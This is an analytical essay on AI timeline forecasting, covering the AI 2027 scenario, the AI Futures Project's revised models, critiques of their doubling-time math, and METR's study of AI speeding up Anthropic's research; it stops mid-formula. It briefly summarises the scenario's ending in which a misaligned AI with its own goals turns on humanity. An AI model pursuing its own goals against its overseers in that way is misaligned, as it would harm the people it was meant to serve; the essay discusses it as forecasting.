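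More recent models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A result like Opus 4.6's should therefore change a forecast for automated coding much more than a forecast for AI that can do every job.

### Reading the jump at Anthropic

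Anthropic's next large model, Mythos Preview, again made it hard to judge how much to infer from one release. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Mythos represented about six months of progress in three months. Its successor, released two months later, seemed to return to the earlier rate of progress. Wiblin concluded in July that the jump probably came from the model's size, reportedly about five times that of earlier Opus models, and that progress had not permanently sped up. He warned that he had only two data points.

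But in November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The apparent return to a normal pace in early summer now looks more like noise than the end of a temporary jump.

Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she estimated that the labor speedup was around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. She wrote that if the acceleration keeps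 compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Squaring a number also magnifies any error in it. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Just squaring those limits gives 1.7 and 9, a range wide enough to fit either a useful coding assistant or a transformed research company. Outsiders can't narrow that range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

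Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling. Earlier in the year he had written that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. If Cotra's estimate of ten times is roughly right, his 26% forecast from April is probably out of date.

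## AI 2027: a scenario built around a year

Greenblatt and Cotra each published a few numbers to check against new models. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story that contains many more. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | AI agents order food and add up spreadsheets, but unreliably |
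| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the biggest data centers in the world |
| Early 2026 | AI takes over much of the coding and speeds up OpenBrain's research by about half |
| Mid-2026 | China's government merges the country's AI projects |
| Early 2027 | AI becomes a superhuman coder, and China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| Second half of 2027 | AI overtakes the best human researchers |
| End of 2027 or early 2028 | Superintelligence |

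The story then has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and an AI with goals of its own turns on humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down in time to keep control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took feedback from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario alone in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and export controls on AI chips. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which Astral Codex Ten lists among his misses.

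Writing this way can make a story move too fast. Suppose each of five steps has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. A writer who always picks the more likely duration gets a story that lasts 10 months. But the chance that all five steps are fast is only 8%, and the most likely total is 18 months. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 review of the scenario's early predictions. Lifland answered that the group had not simply picked the most likely step every time, because it also wanted the whole course of events to be plausible.

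The year 2027 was partly left over from an earlier forecast. When the project began in summer 2024, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2027. His median later moved to 2028, but 2027 was still his most likely year, and the group kept it partly "because it would be annoying to change", as Alexander admitted. Alexander's announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Apart from Kokotajlo, the group's members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

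### The model behind the date

The group published a timeline model alongside the story. The group had mostly finished writing before METR's chart of time horizons came out, and Kokotajlo and colleagues said in an online discussion that the chart had not influenced their dates. The model is therefore better evidence that 2027 was defensible than of how the group chose that year.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written with the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates when a company would have a superhuman coder. It defines this as AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't include deciding which experiments to run.

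One method extended METR's time-horizon trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent rates. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work. Because METR's tasks are tidier, he raised this to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's figure was six weeks.

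A ten-year horizon is 20,000 working hours, or 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take until April 2031. Lifland's median was earlier, August 2027, because in the model AI sped up AI research as it improved, and in 40% to 45% of the simulations each doubling also took 10% less time than the one before.

The other method, which Lifland trusted more, started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. A curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best humans on it sometime in 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many more months AI would need to get from there to real work, at the 2024 pace of progress:

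| What AI must learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialized projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
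| Anything the forecasters had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Listing the gaps shows where the forecasters disagreed. FutureSearch gave AI six times as long as Jurkovic did to learn to work without tests. Its caution looks reasonable now, since METR still finds AI much weaker on work that no program can score. But nobody had much data on this gap. Lifland multiplied three guesses together, with the help of an AI model, to get an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months.

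| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending METR's trend | 2027 | 2027 | Not given |
| RE-Bench plus the gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three overall medians were later than 2027. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year to its model's date because governments might intervene and companies might have setbacks or not make a superhuman coder their top priority.

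### An infinite horizon by December 2028

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the simulations in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and the seventeenth only 25 days. If d is the length of the first doubling and s is the fraction by which each one shrinks, the time needed for n doublings is:

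T(n) = (d ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the total never exceeds d ÷ s. With the model's numbers, this limit is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit between March 2025 and December 2028, when the time horizon becomes infinite.

Changing the starting point shows how little the date depends on what AI could do in 2025. These are the dates for reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon, before any speed-up from AI doing research:

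| Horizon in March 2025 | Each doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 15 seconds | July 2033 | August 2028 |
| 15 billionths of a second | September 2044 | December 2028 |

Making AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays the milestone by more than 13 years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months if it shrinks. The critique is right about this, and it is a serious problem for a model whose dates seem to come from METR's measurements. In these simulations, the date depends mostly on the initial doubling time of 4.5 months and the 10% reduction in that time with each doubling.

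The 10% was a guess, and the original model included no range for it. At 5%, the ten-year horizon arrives in June 2029 instead of April 2028, and at 15% it arrives in July 2027. METR had far too few data points in early 2025 to tell these rates apart.

An infinite horizon isn't absurd, though, since an AI that could complete tasks of any length with 80% reliability would have one. Lifland also argued that doublings should get easier, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. That is a decent reason to expect the doubling time to shrink eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect it to start shrinking at a 15-minute horizon, or by the same percentage every time.

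Later measurements haven't settled whether the doubling time is shrinking or steady. From March 2025, the curve with a shrinking doubling time predicts about five doublings in 18 months, and the steady one predicts four. METR's 50% horizons doubled about 5.3 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This fits the shrinking curve slightly better, but a steady doubling time of three and a half months fits just as well. The two curves differ by less than one doubling so far, which is within METR's margin of error. They would be much easier to tell apart in 2028, but the forecast would be of little use by then.

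### What the forecasters changed

AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms and admits a few mistakes, which the group doesn't think make the model "bad". Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments that doubling times would shrink and apologized for publicizing a graph whose curve did not represent a typical run of the model.

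Lifland had already revised the model in May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. In the new version, doubling times were less likely to shrink at short horizons and more likely to shrink at long ones, and the rate of shrinkage was given a range. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the METR method and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the RE-Bench method. The new treatment of shrinking doubling times accounted for about six months of the change with the METR method. Correcting the original's poor handling of diminishing returns in research added 13 months.

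The revised model still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%. Lifland said the chance would stay above 10% even for someone sure that doubling times would not shrink on their own. The critique therefore weakens the case for 2027 but does not make that year implausible.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research. In their example, AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once it is a superhuman coder. Halfway between those points, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The bug had moved the forecast's median by about nine months. They added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The group replaced the model at the end of the month.

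The main disagreement was over whether to publish such a model at all. Lifland and Jurkovic thought there was too little evidence to forecast advanced AI without intuition, and that writing the guesses down at least lets other people criticize them. That is a good defense of publishing, and the critique supports it. But the simulations and precise-looking dates made the result seem better supported than it was. Lifland himself had not fully trusted the model. He wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he was glad he had kept his own median at 2030 in April 2025, when the model favored December 2028.

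### "Around 2030"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030". Critics said that the forecast in the title had failed, although 2027 was still more than a year away. On 22 November the group added a note to the scenario's front page distinguishing the year it considered most likely from its median forecasts, which were later.

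The note was accurate, but Kokotajlo had changed his mind by about two years, and the critics were entitled to point that out. The group is also partly responsible for the confusion, because it put a single year in the title of a story that reached close to a million people within weeks, and explained what the year meant mainly in places that few of them would read.

### Turning a pace into a date

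The group can check how quickly real events are following the scenario without waiting to see whether 2027 is right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long as predicted.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out to $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June 2025, after about two and a half months. OpenAI therefore reached that valuation at about 40% of the scenario's pace, and the group scored it at 44%.

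To get a date, Lifland and Kokotajlo divide the time the story takes by the pace:

date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) ÷ pace

The starting point, 2025.25, is the beginning of April 2025. The group puts the scenario's Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 2.33 years and arrive around the end of July 2027.

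| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | End of July 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that by late September AI had nearly reached the scores the scenario predicted for August on two benchmarks. A commenter calculated that scores on one of them, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, were growing about a third more slowly than predicted. The reviewer replied that this pace would move the events of January 2027 only to August 2027. That calculation added a third to the 21 months, but progress at two-thirds of the speed takes one and a half times as long, which moves the events to November 2027.

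In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They expected it to slow further because companies would find it harder to keep adding computing power and staff. They therefore moved the period from full coding automation to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about half a year to a year later than the 65% pace alone would imply.

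By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. If 65% was right for the period up to February and 75% for the period up to August, events between the two gradings moved at about 90% of the scenario's speed. Some of that acceleration may not be real, because the group dropped several old predictions from the score, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 that AI had missed.

### What the average hides

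The scores for individual predictions varied widely:

| Measure | Compared with the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| AI company revenue | Slightly ahead: OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion |
| AI company valuations | Far behind at first, about on schedule by spring 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Behind: 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85% |
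| Total computing power | Mostly on schedule |
| Largest training run | Probably behind, though companies reveal little |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Far behind in February 2026 |
| Public attention to AI | The biggest miss, as of August 2026 |
| Merger of China's AI projects | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The average pace depends on how the group combines the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave paces of 58% to 66%, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. A pace of 58% puts the Automated Coder in April 2028, while 84% puts it at the end of April 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, but the method does not require that choice.

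Some measures arguably don't belong in the average. The survey the group used for public attention had shown no progress, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought people were talking about AI far more than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters conceded that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the pace and brought the date forward. The predicted merger in China also hadn't happened, but that is weak evidence about progress at American companies. Chinese models were roughly six months behind, about as far as the scenario had predicted.

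Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% average hid the most important prediction. The scenario's rapid progress in 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the group had estimated that this was moving at only 17% of the scenario's pace. Benchmark scores and data centers could be close to schedule while the process that was supposed to produce superintelligence had barely begun.

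Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading because they had overestimated the speed-up at the *start* of the story. AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published its study of programmers who worked more slowly with AI tools. If the scenario had AI speeding up research by 20% in April 2025 and 40% nine months later, while the true figures were 3% and 23%, the gain would be 20 percentage points in both cases. But the story would reach 23% after about six weeks, so the pace score after nine months would be only 15%.

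The reply explains the low score, but a lower starting level still matters. If the scenario requires a certain speed-up before AI can take over the research, starting further below it means reaching it later. A single average can hide this, as the objection correctly pointed out.

Another reason a high average is weak evidence for the scenario's most dramatic claims is that, up to the end of 2026, the story mostly describes better AI agents, bigger data centers and more revenue, which many people who doubted the rest of it also expected. One skeptic in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* said his expectations differed sharply only from the start of 2027, when human researchers stop being essential to OpenBrain's progress. The speed-up of research is a better test of those claims. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that the speed-up passed the scenario's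 schedule in November and was five months ahead.

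## The AI Futures Project's model: from 2029 to 2028 to 2027

The AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* at the end of December 2025. It has published three updates since then, and its dates have moved earlier each time. Until August, the group's main date was for the Automated Coder (AC), which takes over a company's programming. The last update, in November, switched the main date to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which takes over the research as well.

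| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None given | A new model, with less early help from AI |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None given | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Two new methods, based on coding speed-up and revenue |
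| November 2026 | SAR | Likely 2027 | Likely 2027 | Likely 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

Between August and November, Kokotajlo's date for the SAR moved earlier by a year or more, though his forecast may look almost unchanged. In August he gave the SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's change was larger. He came to expect the SAR in 2027, and a company that no longer needs human researchers doesn't need human programmers either, so his AC date also moved earlier by at least two years.

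### December 2025: a new model and later dates

The group built a model partly because it saw no experts it could defer to. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that experts were nowhere near a consensus on AGI and that most didn't seem to have thought much about forecasting it.

The model simulates progress at a leading AI company in three stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the coding, until effective compute reaches the level needed for an AC. Nobody knows that level, so the forecasters estimate it from something they can measure, which in December was METR's time horizons. In the second, AI acquires what the group calls research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Once AI has enough of it, a company can do without human researchers.

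In the third stage, AI improves AI in a feedback loop that can speed up or slow down. If each doubling of effective compute makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If the next doubling takes three times as much work instead, each one takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

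The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. Most of the change came from the structure of the model rather than from news about AI. In the old model, AI sped up research a great deal before coding was fully automated, and the new model had a smaller early speedup. Kokotajlo wrote that the result clashed with his intuition, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. The next three updates moved his forecast back toward his earlier dates.

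Press coverage made the delay look larger. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as "backpedaling" from 2027. Some reports gave 2034 as the new date, but that was the new model's date for superintelligence, not for automated coding.

### How long a horizon an Automated Coder needs

Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland in December came from their different guesses about the time horizon an AC would need at 80% success. Kokotajlo guessed about three years, and Lifland guessed 125 years. The gap is 5.4 doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling that they then assumed. That is slightly more than the difference between their dates.

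Lifland's horizon of 125 years is longer than any programmer has ever worked on anything, but it sounds less absurd if horizons rise steeply as AI approaches human ability. Kokotajlo defended this idea in the AI Futures Project's discussion with readers. He described a person and an AI working on the same problem, where the AI starts ahead but gains less from each further hour. The AI's time horizon is the point at which the person catches up.

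Suppose the AI's head start is worth one hour of the person's work. If the AI then gains half as much per hour as the person, the person catches up after two hours, which is the AI's horizon. At three-quarters as much, the horizon is four hours, and at seven-eighths it is eight. Each doubling of the horizon needs half as much improvement as the one before. Once the AI gains as much per hour as the person, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

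One reader, a physicist, objected that people and AI systems gain less and less from extra time, and that AI often reaches a ceiling. The physicist also saw no need to require an infinite horizon. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only ten years of it, so, the physicist argued, an AI with an 80% horizon of ten years would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo agreed that real performance flattens out but thought the overall picture still held. He also accepted that someone could reasonably assume steady doublings and a lower horizon requirement, which the model allows.

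That concession makes the horizon a poor basis for a date. Two people can accept all of METR's measurements and still forecast dates years apart, and no result in the next year is likely to show which date is right.

### April 2026: four reasons for mid-2028

In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians forward by about a year and a half, for TED-AI as well as for the AC. They listed four main reasons:

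- They switched to METR's larger task suite, version 1.1.
- They added newly measured models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one.

The forecasters made the third change largely because of the first two, so the list amounts to two changes of mind. The forecasters concluded that horizons were growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo decided that AI had less far to go.

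By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower horizon requirement. In February, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at one hour. If AI's horizon doubled every 5.5 months from there, it would reach three years in November 2031. Doubling every four months brings that forward by 19 months, to April 2030, and lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. Kokotajlo's actual dates were earlier than all of these because in his model the doublings get shorter and AI speeds up the research.

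The group also considered evidence other than METR's tasks. By early February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers at AI companies were also still predicting automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave their views a little weight, because if there had been no such researchers, that would have been good evidence against an early date.

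But the best models had nearly saturated even the larger task suite, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so the forecasters needed something else to extrapolate.

### August 2026: coding speed-up and revenue

In August the group added two other ways to estimate when the AC would arrive. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the other uses revenue. Each forecaster chose how to weight the three methods, and the group gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but people disagree less about how much of it an AC would provide.

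An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 at the AC. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. He thought it was doubling every five months, and 4.25 × 5 is 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028. The date changes a good deal with the inputs:

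| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Arrival of AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | About May 2030 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives some support for each of these inputs. The full model's median for the uplift at AC is 32, but Kokotajlo used 20 because the model does not account for AI's ability to also do coding tasks in wasteful ways. The 4 is the average uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey. The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR trial that found speed-ups of 4% to 20%, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound.

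METR thinks its trial understated the speed-up. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to save them a lot of time on that work. Many now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done.

The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos arrived earlier than Anthropic's long-run trend predicted for a model that capable. If it had arrived on trend, the same growth would have taken about a year, a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

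The two surveys measured slightly different things. The 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and how hard it is for people to judge their own speed-up.

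The forecasters replied, correctly, that a bias distorts the doubling time only if it grows. If staff always report twice the true excess, the reported excess still doubles at the true rate. But enthusiasm for a new model could easily raise the bias, and two surveys are not enough to tell whether that happened.

Another problem, raised by one reader, is that AI could make programmers 20 times faster and still be useless without them, in which case no company would choose to fire them. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do *every* coding task, because the forecasters find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some of them forever. They are probably right about the long run, but uplift surveys can't show when AI will be able to do the last of these tasks, and an AC must be able to do nearly all of them.

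### Revenue, and three methods that agreed

For the revenue method, the group extrapolates the leading AI company's annual revenue and guesses how high it will be when the AC arrives. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score. In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so another tenfold increase would take about a year. Anthropic had been growing at that rate, but OpenAI only three- to fourfold a year (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The forecasters expected Anthropic to slow down and used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 15 months.

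Revenue has the advantage that customers pay for AI they find useful. But it also depends on prices, and on how many of a company's chips are used to serve customers rather than for training and research. A company could earn ten times as much by serving ten times as many people with a model that had hardly improved.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same AC date. He found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and it made him slightly more confident. The pace of events relative to *AI 2027* implied a similar date, so he moved his forecast one month earlier.

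The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for each. All three also feed into one model, so they share its assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

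The final forecasts were also much less alike than the methods. Each forecaster adjusted the model's output by judgment:

| AC forecast, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his dates later, as he had in 2025, to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo made only small changes. His 80% range is just over three years wide, compared with 43 years for Lifland's. Less than three months later, all of them expected a milestone harder than the AC to be reached in 2027.

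### METR's study of Anthropic

The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

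The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimated the newer rate at 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analyzing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settled on a rough doubling and limited this estimate to progress on well-specified tasks.

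Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledged that with public models alone, one could still defend Wiblin's view that Mythos was a single jump. The internal models make that view hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well. This matters for forecasts because the faster growth can continue, while the jump may not happen again.

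METR then asked what had caused the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it. Other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

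Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The company told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop it in the next year.

Mowshowitz infers that the private case must be stronger than the public one. He may be right, since METR's staff formed their view after seeing both. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. The full report would probably give the conclusion more support but not make it certain.

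Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research, even though a company about to sell shares has a motive to look fast. In August it reported a speedup, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report made this claim less firmly. Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

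### From a 1.9-fold acceleration to 2027

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the faster pace came from AI alone. Progress at 1.9 times the historical rate is 0.9 above normal. If AI accounts for 80% of that excess, it adds 0.72, so AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. A guess of 50% would give a multiplier of 1.45.

Since even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a new date for the SAR:

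| Method | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported uplift at Anthropic | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
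| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Median February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, so their dates could be too late. Self-reports could instead lead to dates that are too early. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence within about a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, and the SAR has to come before superintelligence.

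The last method gives the earliest date. The group's model runs many simulations with different values for its uncertain inputs. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these runs reached the SAR by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

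After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected the SAR in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors. They could not settle on why their August model had been so wrong.

The forecast of February 2027 is less than three months away, and there is good reason to doubt it. In the typical run the forecasters kept, AI's research judgment reached the level of a median human researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts, but the tasks had checkable answers. METR's staff still would not use the evaluations AI designed for them.

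### The surprise, and where the figures come from

When a report describes an event that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, but so may the report. Suppose METR would publish a figure like this 60% of the time if AI's speed-up were 1.7 or more, and 5% of the time if it were smaller. With a starting probability of 4%, the speed-up would be at least 1.7 in 40 of 1,000 cases, and METR would publish such a figure in 24 of them. It would also publish one in 48 of the 960 cases where the speed-up was smaller. The probability that the speed-up is at least 1.7 would then be one in three, and most of the discarded runs would still be possible.

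The group can reasonably reply that 4% was too low to begin with. The forecasters had guessed the inputs behind it, and people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster pace for months. Both points support an earlier date than August's, but they give less support to discarding every run that fails to match METR's figure.

The six methods are also far from independent, because most of them depend on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its surveys or its account of how much work AI does. If the company's staff overrate their tools, or new models are less useful than their benchmark scores imply, several of the dates will be too early.

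Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, then argued against the 2027 forecast in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models but not in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips, since they would otherwise have to wait for results.

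The size of this effect depends on how research works. Greenblatt proposed a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

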